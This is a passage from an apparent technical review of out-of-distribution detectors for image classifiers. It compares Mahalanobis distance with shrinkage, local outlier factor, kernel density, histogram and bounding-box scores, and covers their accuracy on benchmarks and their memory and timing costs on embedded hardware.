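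The usual remedy for having too few examples per class is to pool all classes into one shared covariance matrix, as the standard Mahalanobis detector does. With 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, this gives a million examples, but it assumes that all classes have the same covariance. In 2020, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* dropped that assumption and fitted a separate covariance matrix to each class after reducing the number of features. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) cautions that such estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, especially with small training sets. However, *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* removed up to 90% of the feature dimensions while keeping 99.5% of the information.

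Shrinkage is the other main remedy. It mixes the estimated matrix Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α · m · I

Here m is the average variance over all directions, and α lies between 0 and 1. If m is 1 and α is 0.1, an estimated variance of 0 rises to 0.1, while a variance of 10 falls only to 9.1. An offset of 1 in the direction with zero estimated variance then adds 10 to the squared distance instead of an infinite amount. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses the training data to calculate the α that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix.

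The clearest test of shrinkage comes from text. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained a language model to sort chatbot requests using five examples per class. The AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance matrix of the model's 768 features from 60 examples, and 0.99 when they estimated it from about 30,000 examples without retraining the model on them. The lower score therefore came from the covariance estimate rather than the features.

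A team with only five examples per class does not have the other 30,000, so Talur and colleagues compared estimators that work with few examples. The table gives AUROC on four data sets. "Diagonal" keeps each feature's variance and sets all covariances to zero.

| Data set, five examples per class | Ordinary estimate | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
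| SNIPS | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| CLINC150 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

Shrinkage helped most where examples were scarcest. CLINC150 has 150 classes, so even five examples per class gave 750 in total, and with ten per class the ordinary estimate did as well as shrinkage. The diagonal column shows that ignoring every correlation barely hurt detection here. With very little data, the independence assumption behind histogram scores may therefore do less harm than a badly estimated covariance matrix.

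Pooling and shrinkage are still used for images. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, apply both to 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 object detector. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.951 on one set of unknown objects and 0.975 on another, with BDD100K driving scenes as ID data. It also scales features to unit length and compares each box only with boxes of similar size, so shrinkage alone does not explain the result.

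*ReMaD* (2026) instead discards the directions with almost no variance before inverting the matrix. Like MathWorks' variance cutoff, this can remove evidence as well as noise. When Janiak and colleagues recalculated the score using only some of the principal components, one vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance ones. Shrinkage raises small variances but leaves large ones nearly unchanged, so if an OOD input differs only in a high-variance direction, that difference still adds little to the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) studies this problem in a detector that uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

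### The local outlier factor as an alternative

Some researchers concluded that high-dimensional features were a reason to give up the covariance matrix. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, proposed using the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded an input's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

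1. Find the k stored examples nearest to the input. Szyc and colleagues used 20.
2. Average the distances to them and take the inverse as the local density. A distance shorter than that neighbour's own distance to its k-th neighbour counts as the longer of the two, which steadies the result.
3. Calculate the local density of each neighbour in the same way.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the input's density.

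A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 is ordinary, and a larger one means the input lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. LOF assumes no particular shape for the data and would flag the odd input in all three small data sets.

In a simulation with 1,000 features and 1,000 examples per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, while LOF stayed above 0.8. A later simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues gave a similar result for 2,000 features and two classes of 1,000 examples. With ten times as many examples, Mahalanobis distance came close to LOF.

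Both simulations put Mahalanobis distance at a disadvantage. In the later one, the two classes together had only as many examples as there were features, so even the pooled covariance matrix had no inverse. The simulated features were also uncorrelated with equal variances, which makes Euclidean distance, which LOF uses, the right measure. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave half the ID features a correlation of 0.5 and left the OOD features uncorrelated, their measure of how well Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups rose about thirteenfold.

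LOF's gains over Mahalanobis distance were smaller on real images. With a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the full 2018 Mahalanobis method missed 46% of OOD images, LOF missed 36%, and a version with a separate LOF model per class missed 34%. With ImageNet as ID data and photographs of other classes as OOD data, Mahalanobis distance missed 28% and LOF 26%. With EfficientNet-B3, Mahalanobis distance was slightly better, missing 8% against LOF's 9%.

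Szyc and colleagues also tested LOF on the last layer alone, which they describe as free of hyperparameters. It missed 44% of the ImageNet-type OOD images for the ResNet and 31% for EfficientNet, far more than the Mahalanobis method did. They also varied how they condensed the features, which an engineer would have to choose. Most of their ImageNet tests used only the first 50 classes as ID data.

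The conclusions of the same group's 2022 study were more cautious. The table gives the study's AUROC values for four versions of the distance and for LOF, all on final-layer features.

| ID data and network | OOD images | Euclidean | Diagonal | Pooled covariance | Covariance per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
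| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | House numbers | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | House numbers | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |

Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that there is "no best or worst method". Even on images of random noise, the diagonal version missed 54% with the ResNet, and LOF missed 19% with the DenseNet.

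These results are also evidence against sample size as the main explanation. The pooled covariance was estimated from 50,000 images, yet it did worst on the two near-OOD tests. The per-class matrices did better with only 5,000 images each for the ResNet and 500 each for the DenseNet. Ren and colleagues identified a more likely cause, which is that many low-variance directions add to the distance without separating ID from OOD inputs.

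There is little later evidence on LOF, but plenty on the simpler k-nearest-neighbour distance, which also needs no covariance matrix. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101, Müller and Hein found that it missed 53.6% of OOD images, compared with 45.9% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 43.5% for Mahalanobis distance with features scaled to unit length. Over all 44 networks, it missed 48.9% on average, also more than Mahalanobis distance with or without scaling. Nearest neighbours did slightly better than plain Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100, missing 50.9% against 52.5%, and much better on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, missing 47.0% against 95.5%. Scaling reduced the Mahalanobis figure for that network to 44.5%. Unscaled features were therefore often a bigger problem than the Gaussian assumption, which partly answers the 2021 papers' title question.

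### What to measure on a given network

A team can test most of these assumptions with ID data alone. To check whether it has enough training images, it can compare their average squared distance with that of new ID images. By the formula above, keeping the difference to 10% requires about 11 times as many training images as features, or about 22,500 images for 2,048 features. A larger difference can also arise because networks fit their training images more closely than new ones. Maciejewski and colleagues found a difference even for Euclidean distance, which doesn't use a covariance matrix.

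Müller and Hein tested whether the features were Gaussian by subtracting the class means and comparing the sorted values along several directions with those expected from a Gaussian. In SwinV2 and DeiT3, extreme values were far more common than expected, which fits the heavy-tailed feature lengths they found in such networks. A histogram of a single class would also reveal two clusters within it, if plotted along a direction that separates them.

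Their test of the shared covariance compares each class matrix Σ_c with the pooled matrix Σ:

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

deviation = [2 · tr(A²) + tr(A)²] / [D(D + 2)]

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the average squared relative difference in variance over all directions, so 0 means the class has exactly the shared shape. The calculation inverts only the pooled matrix, so it also works for classes with fewer images than features.

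Histogram-based scores assume that the principal components are independent. The ring violates this assumption, since one feature is small in magnitude when the other is large, but it would pass MathWorks' correlation check because the features have a correlation of zero. Correlating the squared values as well helps catch this dependence, since the squares have a correlation of about −0.86 on the ring.

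KDE depends most on how many directions the data vary in. The local intrinsic dimension estimates this number from the distances between neighbouring examples. For a thin ring in two features, it is about 1. If it is far below the number of features, stored examples may cover the ordinary inputs much better than the feature count suggests.

Janiak and colleagues predict how well Mahalanobis distance will work from the same quantity, multiplied by how steeply the within-class variances fall from the largest component to the smallest. Across their networks, a lower product went with fewer misses for all the Mahalanobis variants they tested. A team could use the product to choose between candidate networks before it has any OOD images, but there is no fixed value below which a detector is good enough.

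## Computing time and memory at run time

A detector that suits a network's features must also be small enough for the device's memory and fast enough to finish before the next frame arrives. Engineers fit the detector once, on a development computer, but the device has to store the fitted model and score every input.

### Cost formulas

In the table, D is the number of features, C the number of classes and n the number of training images. The per-channel kernel density estimate (KDE) stores m of those images, each histogram has B bins, and q is the number of principal components kept. The table omits minor terms and the work of running the network.

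| Detector | Fitting | Numbers stored | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | n·D² + D³ | D² + C·D | D² + C·D multiplications |
| Joint KDE | n²·D/2 to cross-validate the bandwidth | n·D | n·D multiplications, n exponentials |
| Per-channel KDE | sorting m values per channel | m·D | m·D kernel evaluations |
| Histograms, no rotation | n·D | D·B | D look-ups |
| Histograms, full rotation | n·D² + D³ | D² + D·B | D² multiplications, D look-ups |
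| Histograms, q components | n·D² + D³ | q·D + q·B | q·D multiplications, q look-ups |

The Mahalanobis row assumes a shortcut. Engineers can factor the inverse covariance matrix as Σ⁻¹ = WᵀW, which turns the squared distance into an ordinary one:

d_c(z) = ‖Wz − Wμ_c‖²

Computing every Wμ_c in advance lets the device multiply the feature vector by W once and then compare the result with C stored vectors. Applying the original formula separately to each class takes about C times as much work. The shortcut requires all classes to share a covariance matrix. If each class has its own, the device must store C matrices and multiply by each of them.

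Fitting time is rarely a reason to choose one detector over another, because running the network over the training images takes far longer than fitting the detector. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, needs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image, or about 90 trillion for 50,000 images. Computing a covariance matrix for 512 features adds 13 billion, and cross-validating a joint kernel estimate adds 640 billion, which is still less than 1% of the network's total.

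### A worked budget

Suppose a network has 512 features and 10 classes, with 50,000 training images, and the device uses 4 bytes per number.

| Detector | Memory | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1.07 MB | 267,000 multiplications |
| Joint KDE, all 50,000 images | 102 MB | 25.6 million multiplications, 50,000 exponentials |
| Per-channel KDE, 5,000 images | 10.2 MB | 2.56 million kernel evaluations |
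| Histograms, 100 bins, no rotation | 0.20 MB | 512 look-ups |
| Histograms, full rotation | 1.25 MB | 262,000 multiplications, 512 look-ups |
| Histograms, 50 components | 0.12 MB | 25,600 multiplications, 50 look-ups |

All of these methods need little computation compared with the ResNet-18, which has 512 features in its last layer before the class scores. Mahalanobis distance adds about 0.015% to the network's multiplications, and the joint kernel estimate adds 1.4%.

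Multiplication counts make the kernel methods look faster than they are. The joint estimate uses each stored number only once per frame, so at 30 frames a second the processor has to read about 3 GB every second. The Mahalanobis matrix is small enough to stay in the fast cache memory of many processors. Each of the per-channel estimate's 2.56 million kernel evaluations includes an exponential. If an exponential takes as long as ten multiplications, this detector is about as slow as the joint estimate, although it stores a tenth as many images.

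Histograms are by far the cheapest detector only if engineers skip the rotation into principal components. A full rotation multiplies the feature vector by a 512 by 512 matrix, just as Mahalanobis distance does, and the histograms then add to the memory. Keeping 50 components cuts the multiplications tenfold, but a Mahalanobis distance over the same 50 components would be just as cheap. The really low cost therefore belongs to the unrotated version, which accepts the odd input in the correlated pair. (Bins with equal counts cost slightly more than the table shows. The device must store their edges, which doubles the memory, and find the right bin with about seven comparisons per feature.)

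The way engineers condense the layer can affect time and memory more than their choice of detector. MathWorks' function flattens the layer, which for 512 channels can leave 401,408 numbers instead of 512, one per channel. A full rotation matrix for that many numbers would take up 644 GB. The vehicle example has 177 training images, so there are at most 176 components to keep, but rotating into all of them would still take 283 MB, plus 71 million multiplications per image.

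### Scoring every pixel

To show where an unfamiliar object is in a scene, the detector needs to score each position instead of giving the whole image one score. A segmentation network can supply the feature vector for each position. The stored model stays the same size, but the amount of computation grows with the number of positions. The table applies the same budget to an image of 1,024 by 512 pixels, first with one position for every 8 by 8 pixels and then with one for every pixel.

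| Detector | Coarse grid, 8,192 positions | Every pixel, 524,288 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 2.2 billion multiplications | 140 billion |
| Joint KDE | 210 billion multiplications | 13 trillion |
| Per-channel KDE | 21 billion kernel evaluations | 1.3 trillion |
| Histograms, no rotation | 4.2 million look-ups | 268 million |

Running a ResNet-18 over an image this size takes about 19 billion multiplications. On the coarse grid, Mahalanobis distance adds about 12% to that, while the joint kernel estimate needs 11 times as much computation as the network. At full resolution, even Mahalanobis distance needs seven times as much computation as the network. Unrotated histograms need much less at this resolution, so a team that needs a score for every pixel may have to accept their independence assumption or sharply cut the number of features.

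### Published measurements

Three studies measured memory or time on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) compared Mahalanobis distance with a method named embedding density, which counts the stored training vectors close to the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming et al., 2022) timed the computation of the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao et al., 2025) compared the nearest-neighbour distance with two kernel methods that use fewer computing resources. None of the three timed a kernel density estimate, but a nearest-neighbour detector stores the same vectors and computes the same distances.

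| Study | Detector | Memory | Time added per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii and Kasianov | Mahalanobis | 400 MB | about 0 |
| Kazanskii and Kasianov | Embedding density | 8 GB | 3 ms |
| Sun and colleagues | Mahalanobis | – | 28.8 ms |
| Sun and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, all images | – | 3.3 ms |
| Sun and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | – | about 0 |
| Fang and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, all images | 20 GiB | 15.6 ms |
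| Fang and colleagues | Kernel method, random features | 93 MiB | 0.46 ms |
| Fang and colleagues | Kernel method, selected images | 83 MiB | 0.21 ms |

The measurements confirm that memory grows with the training set for methods that store examples but not for Mahalanobis distance. But measured memory is well above what the formulas give. The Mahalanobis model for 2,048 features and 1,000 classes needs only 25 MB, so most of the 400 MB is probably the network and its working memory. The stored vectors should take 3.9 GB in the embedding-density test and about 10 GiB in the nearest-neighbour test, roughly half of what the studies measured. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute their excess to extra density statistics of about the same size as the vectors. A team planning a device should allow for at least twice the size given by n·D.

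The times are harder to compare. Sun et al. and Fang et al. used the same software library to search the same number of vectors of the same length, yet one search took almost five times as long as the other. Embedding density took 3 ms on a laptop processor because it used an approximate search. The search was a small part of the total time, since the method's network, DINOv2, took about 50 ms per image.

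Mahalanobis distance took 28.8 ms, which is the most surprising result because the whole network took only 7 ms. With the shortcut, the distance should need about 6 million multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues used. Without the shortcut, it needs 4.2 billion for 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. The 2018 method also alters each input before scoring it, which takes a backward pass and a second forward pass. Omitting the shortcut or altering the inputs could each explain much of the delay, but the plain score can be computed with the shortcut and on unaltered inputs.

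Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the 2018 method needs 4.0 times the arithmetic of the network alone. They attributed the increase to both the backward pass and the large matrix products, without separating the two. A backward pass to the input takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the first forward pass, the backward pass and the second forward pass make up about 3 of the 4.0. The input change requires the last two of these passes, so it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the extra arithmetic. This fits the timings of Erdil and colleagues, who also attributed the extra time to the input change.

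### Shrinking a detector that stores examples

The simplest way to reduce the memory and time a kernel or nearest-neighbour detector needs is to store fewer examples. Both fall in proportion to the number stored, and the average over a random subset is an unbiased estimate of the average over the full training set. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of ImageNet, about ten images per class, with almost no change in detection. Storing each number in one byte instead of four would shrink the joint estimate in the budget from 102 MB to 26 MB, but would add small rounding errors to the distances.

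A second option is to replace the stored examples with random features. For a Gaussian kernel k, engineers draw M random vectors ω_i from a Gaussian and M random angles u_i between 0 and 2π, and compute

φ_i(z) = √(2/M) · cos(ω_i·z + u_i)

The product φ(z)·φ(z′) is then approximately k(z, z′). Because the kernel has become a simple product, engineers can average φ over the training set in advance:

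(1/n) · Σᵢ k(z, zᵢ) ≈ φ(z) · φ̄, where φ̄ = (1/n) · Σᵢ φ(zᵢ)

The device stores the random vectors and one average, and the amount of computation no longer depends on n. With M = 4,096, the joint estimate in the budget would need 8.4 MB and 2.1 million multiplications, about a twelfth of the original requirement.

The approximation error can be as large as about 1/√M, or 0.016 on a scale where a single kernel peaks at 1. This is harmless where training data are dense, but an alarm threshold lies where the density is low, and there the error can exceed the density itself. The approximate density can even be negative, in which case its logarithm is undefined.

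Fang and colleagues use random features for a different score. They scale each feature vector to unit length, compute φ, and find the principal components of the φ vectors from the training set. The score is the reconstruction error, the length of the part of a new φ vector that the main components cannot reproduce. Their other version uses the Nyström method, which compares the input with 2,048 selected training images instead of using random vectors. They select the images on which the network was least confident, because these tend to lie near the edge of the training data.

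Both versions take less than half a millisecond on a desktop graphics card once the network has produced the features. Computing time grows at least in proportion to M·D, because each random feature requires a product with the whole feature vector. Fang and colleagues give it as proportional to M alone, which treats D, the length of the feature vector, as fixed. Their 4,096 random vectors of length 2,048 occupy 32 MiB, about a third of the measured memory. Even these compressed kernel methods therefore need more memory than the 25 MB Mahalanobis model for the same network.

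The most effective option for the per-channel estimate is to store each density as a table of points, as MathWorks' kernel option does. Storing 100 points per channel reduces the memory from the budget's 10.2 MB to 0.2 MB. It also replaces the 2.56 million kernel evaluations with 512 interpolations, which take almost the same amount of computation as histograms. A table for the joint estimate is impossible for the same reason that a joint histogram is.

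### Embedded processors

Most of these timings come from desktop graphics cards or laptops. Only *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) directly timed Mahalanobis distance on a small processor, a Cortex-M4F microcontroller. It used 64 features from a reservoir, which is a light recurrent network with fixed connections. Computing one distance at the end of each recording added less than 1% to the running time.

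That figure understates the time needed to compute one distance, because the study computed a single distance per recording and averaged its time over the recording's 195 windows. One distance may therefore take up to about twice as long as updating the reservoir for one window. A vision system that scores every frame can't spread the time this way, although its network is also far larger than the reservoir. Memory would be a bigger obstacle on this board, whose 512 KB of flash storage could hold the unrotated histograms but not the Mahalanobis model in the budget.

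For camera systems, the available measurements on embedded hardware are of detectors that are themselves neural networks. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested two of these on small robot cars with a Jetson Nano or a Raspberry Pi. Shrinking the input images and reducing the precision of the numbers cut the response time by 37.5% for one detector and 51.2% for the other, and slightly lowered AUROC. On the Jetson's graphics processor, however, 16-bit numbers were usually slower than 32-bit ones, probably because converting between formats took time.

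They also show that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during a detection that takes one second, and 2.8 metres during one that takes 100 milliseconds. One of their detectors combined the last 20 frames, or one second of video at their frame rate, so its alarm might have been delayed even if the calculation took no time.

An OOD detector can also slow down the network it is meant to protect. In *Demo Abstract* (2022), a robot car with 2 GB of memory had to make an emergency stop when confetti, standing in for snow, fell in front of it. The OOD detector responded within 800 milliseconds and the car kept to its lane, but the object detector became much slower when all the tasks ran together, probably because the memory was full and the system kept moving data in and out of storage. On such a board, the 102 MB needed for a joint kernel estimate could be a problem even if its multiplications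 were not, and an 8 GB model would not fit in memory.

In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) train a smaller network to imitate a larger OOD detector. They point out that the detector shares the processor with the main network, so it must be small and fast to meet hard deadlines. The post-hoc detectors compared here avoid much of this problem because they reuse features the main network has already computed.

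### Predictable running time

For a safety case, engineers need an upper limit on the running time, not just an average, because a late alarm may be as useless as a missed one. This limit is called the worst-case execution time, and the aviation standard DO-178C requires code reviewers to check worst-case timing. The limit is easiest to establish if the program performs the same steps for every input.

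Plain Mahalanobis distance has a predictable running time, since the number of multiplications depends only on the feature dimension D and the number of classes C. Histograms with equal-width bins are also predictable, and a binary search through 100 unequal bins takes at most seven comparisons. A joint kernel density estimate that uses every stored example is slow, but its running time is equally predictable.

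The usual ways of speeding up a search weaken this guarantee. Kazanskii and Kasianov used an approximate index that moves through a graph of stored vectors towards the input and checks only a small fraction of them. The number checked depends on the input, and an unfamiliar input may well lead the search along an unusual path. The search can also miss near neighbours, and they attribute small irregularities in their results partly to these misses. For a certified device, an exhaustive search of a small subset of examples is easier to justify than an approximate search of all of them.

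Kernel density estimation can slow down on inputs far from the training data, because the exponentials can become so small that some processors handle them more slowly. The detector would then be slowest on the inputs it is meant to catch, unless engineers set such values to zero. Even a fixed list of operations can vary in running time if other programs compete for the cache and memory.

A useful timing test therefore includes the slow cases as well as the average. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports both for a neural-network detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a more powerful embedded computer. The mean was 4.98 ms, 95% of runs finished within 6.52 ms, and the slowest took 8.92 ms, almost 80% longer than the mean. The slowest observed run is much better evidence of the worst case than an average over a batch of images, though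 it does not prove an upper limit.

There seems to be no published test that compares Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation and histogram scores on the same embedded board. Such a test would use the same network and features for all three, score one frame at a time while the network is running, and include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Until someone publishes one, the formulas are a good guide to how much memory each detector needs and which detectors need more computation, but a team has to measure the running time on its own device.

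## Detection quality in same-data comparisons

A fair test of Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation (KDE) and histogram scores would use the same network, feature vectors and test images for all three. None of the comparisons below does this on a perception task. Each leaves out at least one detector or gives the detectors different features.

The closest test of a Gaussian against a kernel density estimate (KDE) on images is still the 2020 table by Erdil and colleagues. Switching between the two on single channels changed the average miss rate by less than one percentage point. For newer networks, the comparison has to use nearest-neighbour distance in place of KDE, since it ranks inputs in much the same way.

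### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours on OpenOOD

OpenOOD supplies trained networks and sorted test images, so detectors from different papers can be tested on the same inputs. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) covers 40 methods on six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also cleaned the test sets, for example by removing 1,203 Tiny ImageNet photographs that overlapped with CIFAR. Otherwise, a detector that correctly accepted a photograph of a known class would have been marked wrong.

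The table gives AUROC for near-OOD inputs, then far-OOD inputs, from the 2026 compilation in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and Swin-T is a small transformer.

| ID data and network | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
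| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.554 / 0.743 | 0.770 / 0.864 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.735 / 0.860 | 0.790 / 0.926 | 0.801 / 0.926 | 0.741 / 0.908 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 0.768 / 0.863 | 0.752 / 0.915 | 0.783 / 0.923 | 0.716 / 0.894 |

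The plain Mahalanobis score does worse than the softmax confidence it was meant to replace with all four ResNets, but it beats nearest neighbours with both transformers, on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Feature length is probably part of the reason it does poorly with ResNets. The benchmark scales features to unit length for its nearest-neighbour detector but not for its Mahalanobis detector, and Müller and Hein have since shown that this scaling can help considerably.

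Relative Mahalanobis distance is the most consistent of the distance scores. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, it is better than nearest neighbours at detecting near-OOD inputs but worse at detecting far-OOD ones.

For near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, none of the distance scores beats the softmax confidence that the network already provides. A team mainly concerned with unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones may therefore gain very little from adding one of these detectors to a ResNet.

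### Histograms and boxes

*Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms* comes closest to a three-way comparison. Its histogram detector comes from work on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, but the paper tests it on OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-18s, three for each data set. The first version is a plain histogram score with 200 bins per feature. The second uses 50 bins and adds the logarithm of the softmax confidence, with a weight of 0.1.

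Results on the same CIFAR benchmarks are also available for Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), which stores only the ranges of feature values. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training images of each class into clusters. The number of clusters is about the square root of the number of images, or roughly 70 for a CIFAR-10 class.
2. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every feature.
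3. For a new image, count the features that fall outside each cluster's limits, using only clusters of the class that the network predicted. The score is the smallest count.

Using clusters makes up for much of the detail lost through the coarse limits. One box around the ring from the earlier example would accept its empty centre, but many small boxes placed along the ring would exclude the centre. BBAS therefore records less detail about each feature than a histogram does, but more about which values occur together.

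The next table compares AUROC on the two CIFAR benchmarks. "Last" means the penultimate layer, which distance detectors normally use.

| Detector | Features | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | Last | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 |
| Nearest neighbours | Last | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| Boxes | Last | 0.900 / 0.925 | 0.796 / 0.835 |
| Boxes | Last and two earlier levels | 0.907 / 0.945 | 0.775 / 0.880 |
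| Boxes | Last and four earlier levels | 0.907 / 0.955 | 0.762 / 0.899 |
| Histograms | Several layers | 0.889 / 0.951 | 0.683 / 0.866 |
| Histograms with softmax | Several layers | 0.891 / 0.952 | 0.753 / 0.882 |

The first three rows suggest that the choice of layer explains much of why histograms look strong on far-OOD inputs and weak on near-OOD ones. On the last layer alone, boxes, nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance score within about one point of one another. Adding earlier layers to the boxes raises far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 by more than six points and lowers near-OOD AUROC by more than three. Nobody has published the matching test for histograms on the last layer alone, so their far-OOD advantage could come from the extra layers.

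Histograms are also much weaker on photographs of scenes than their far-OOD average suggests. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, they reached 0.975 on handwritten digits and 0.969 on house numbers, but only 0.647 on scenes, where relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.834. Scenes are surely the more relevant test for a vehicle camera.

A weighted version of BBAS computes the count for every class and averages the counts, using the network's softmax confidences as weights. Suppose an image breaks 5 limits of class A's best-fitting box and 60 of class B's. If the network is 98% confident in A and 2% in B, the score is 6.1. If it is 50% confident in each, the score is 32.5, so doubt about the class counts as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

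On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, this weighting raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.755 to 0.786 and far-OOD AUROC from 0.918 to 0.951. A distance score could use softmax confidence in the same way, so these gains don't show that boxes describe features better than distances do. The unweighted boxes are the fairer comparison. On transformers, their near-OOD AUROC was higher than that of relative Mahalanobis distance (0.820 against 0.801 for ViT-B/16, and 0.813 against 0.783 for Swin-T), but their far-OOD AUROC was about two points lower.

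### Two scores combined

If Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours fail on different inputs, adding their scores might help. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) tried this in *COMBOOD*, using a separate set of features for each score. The nearest-neighbour score uses penultimate-layer features scaled to unit length. The Mahalanobis score uses only the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer, a few dozen numbers for a ResNet-18. These extremes carry information about magnitude that scaling to unit length removes.

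The combined confidence that an input is familiar is

−√D · log r + log g(x)

Here r is the distance to the nearest neighbours, D is the number of features and g(x) is the density of a single Gaussian fitted to the extremes. A true nearest-neighbour density estimate would multiply log r by D. Using √D instead is a design choice that does not follow from probability theory. With 512 features, it reduces the weight on log r from 512 to about 23, which increases the relative influence of the Gaussian term.

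| ID data and network | Gaussian on extremes, near / far | Nearest neighbours, near / far | Combined, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.848 / 0.905 | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.911 / 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.708 / 0.795 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.788 / 0.859 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.628 / 0.882 | 0.808 / 0.980 | 0.814 / 0.984 |

The combination beat nearest neighbours in five of the six averages and lost on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, where the Gaussian part is weak. Most gains were small. The largest, on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, came from house numbers (0.977 against 0.842) and textures, though the combination did worse than nearest neighbours on handwritten digits and scenes. Rajasekaran and colleagues also tested scanned documents, and nearest neighbours got 79 of 500 images wrong while the combination got 39 wrong.

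*DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy, describes a second hybrid, which does include kernel densities. The method takes the largest value in each channel and computes how extreme it is among the training images of a class. It models these extremeness values with a one-dimensional kernel density, then adds the log densities over the channels as if the channels were independent. This gives one number per class, and the layer's score is the average distance from this list of numbers to the lists for the five nearest training images.

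The study reports its own runs of every competing detector on the same networks, which is a strength. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, its method missed 14.5% of CIFAR-100 images at the 95% threshold, while the 2018 Mahalanobis method missed 37.5%. With a DenseNet, the figures were 25.6% and 56.4%.

The kernels account for only part of this improvement. An older method in the same test, MaSF, also starts from the largest value in each channel but uses standard statistical tests instead of kernels and neighbours. It missed 20.3% with the ResNet and 42.8% with the DenseNet. With the ResNet, MaSF therefore achieved about three-quarters of the new method's improvement over Mahalanobis distance without any density estimate. The new method's AUROC of 0.971 is surprisingly high for this pair of data sets. The best of the 17 detectors in the histogram study reached 0.901 on the same pair with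 a ResNet-18. The networks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the higher one needs an independent replication.

### Extreme training features

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains why extreme training features harm distance-based detectors. Some stored values are so far from the average that they are closer to near-OOD inputs than to ordinary ID ones, so the detector can match an unfamiliar input to a neighbour that few normal inputs resemble.

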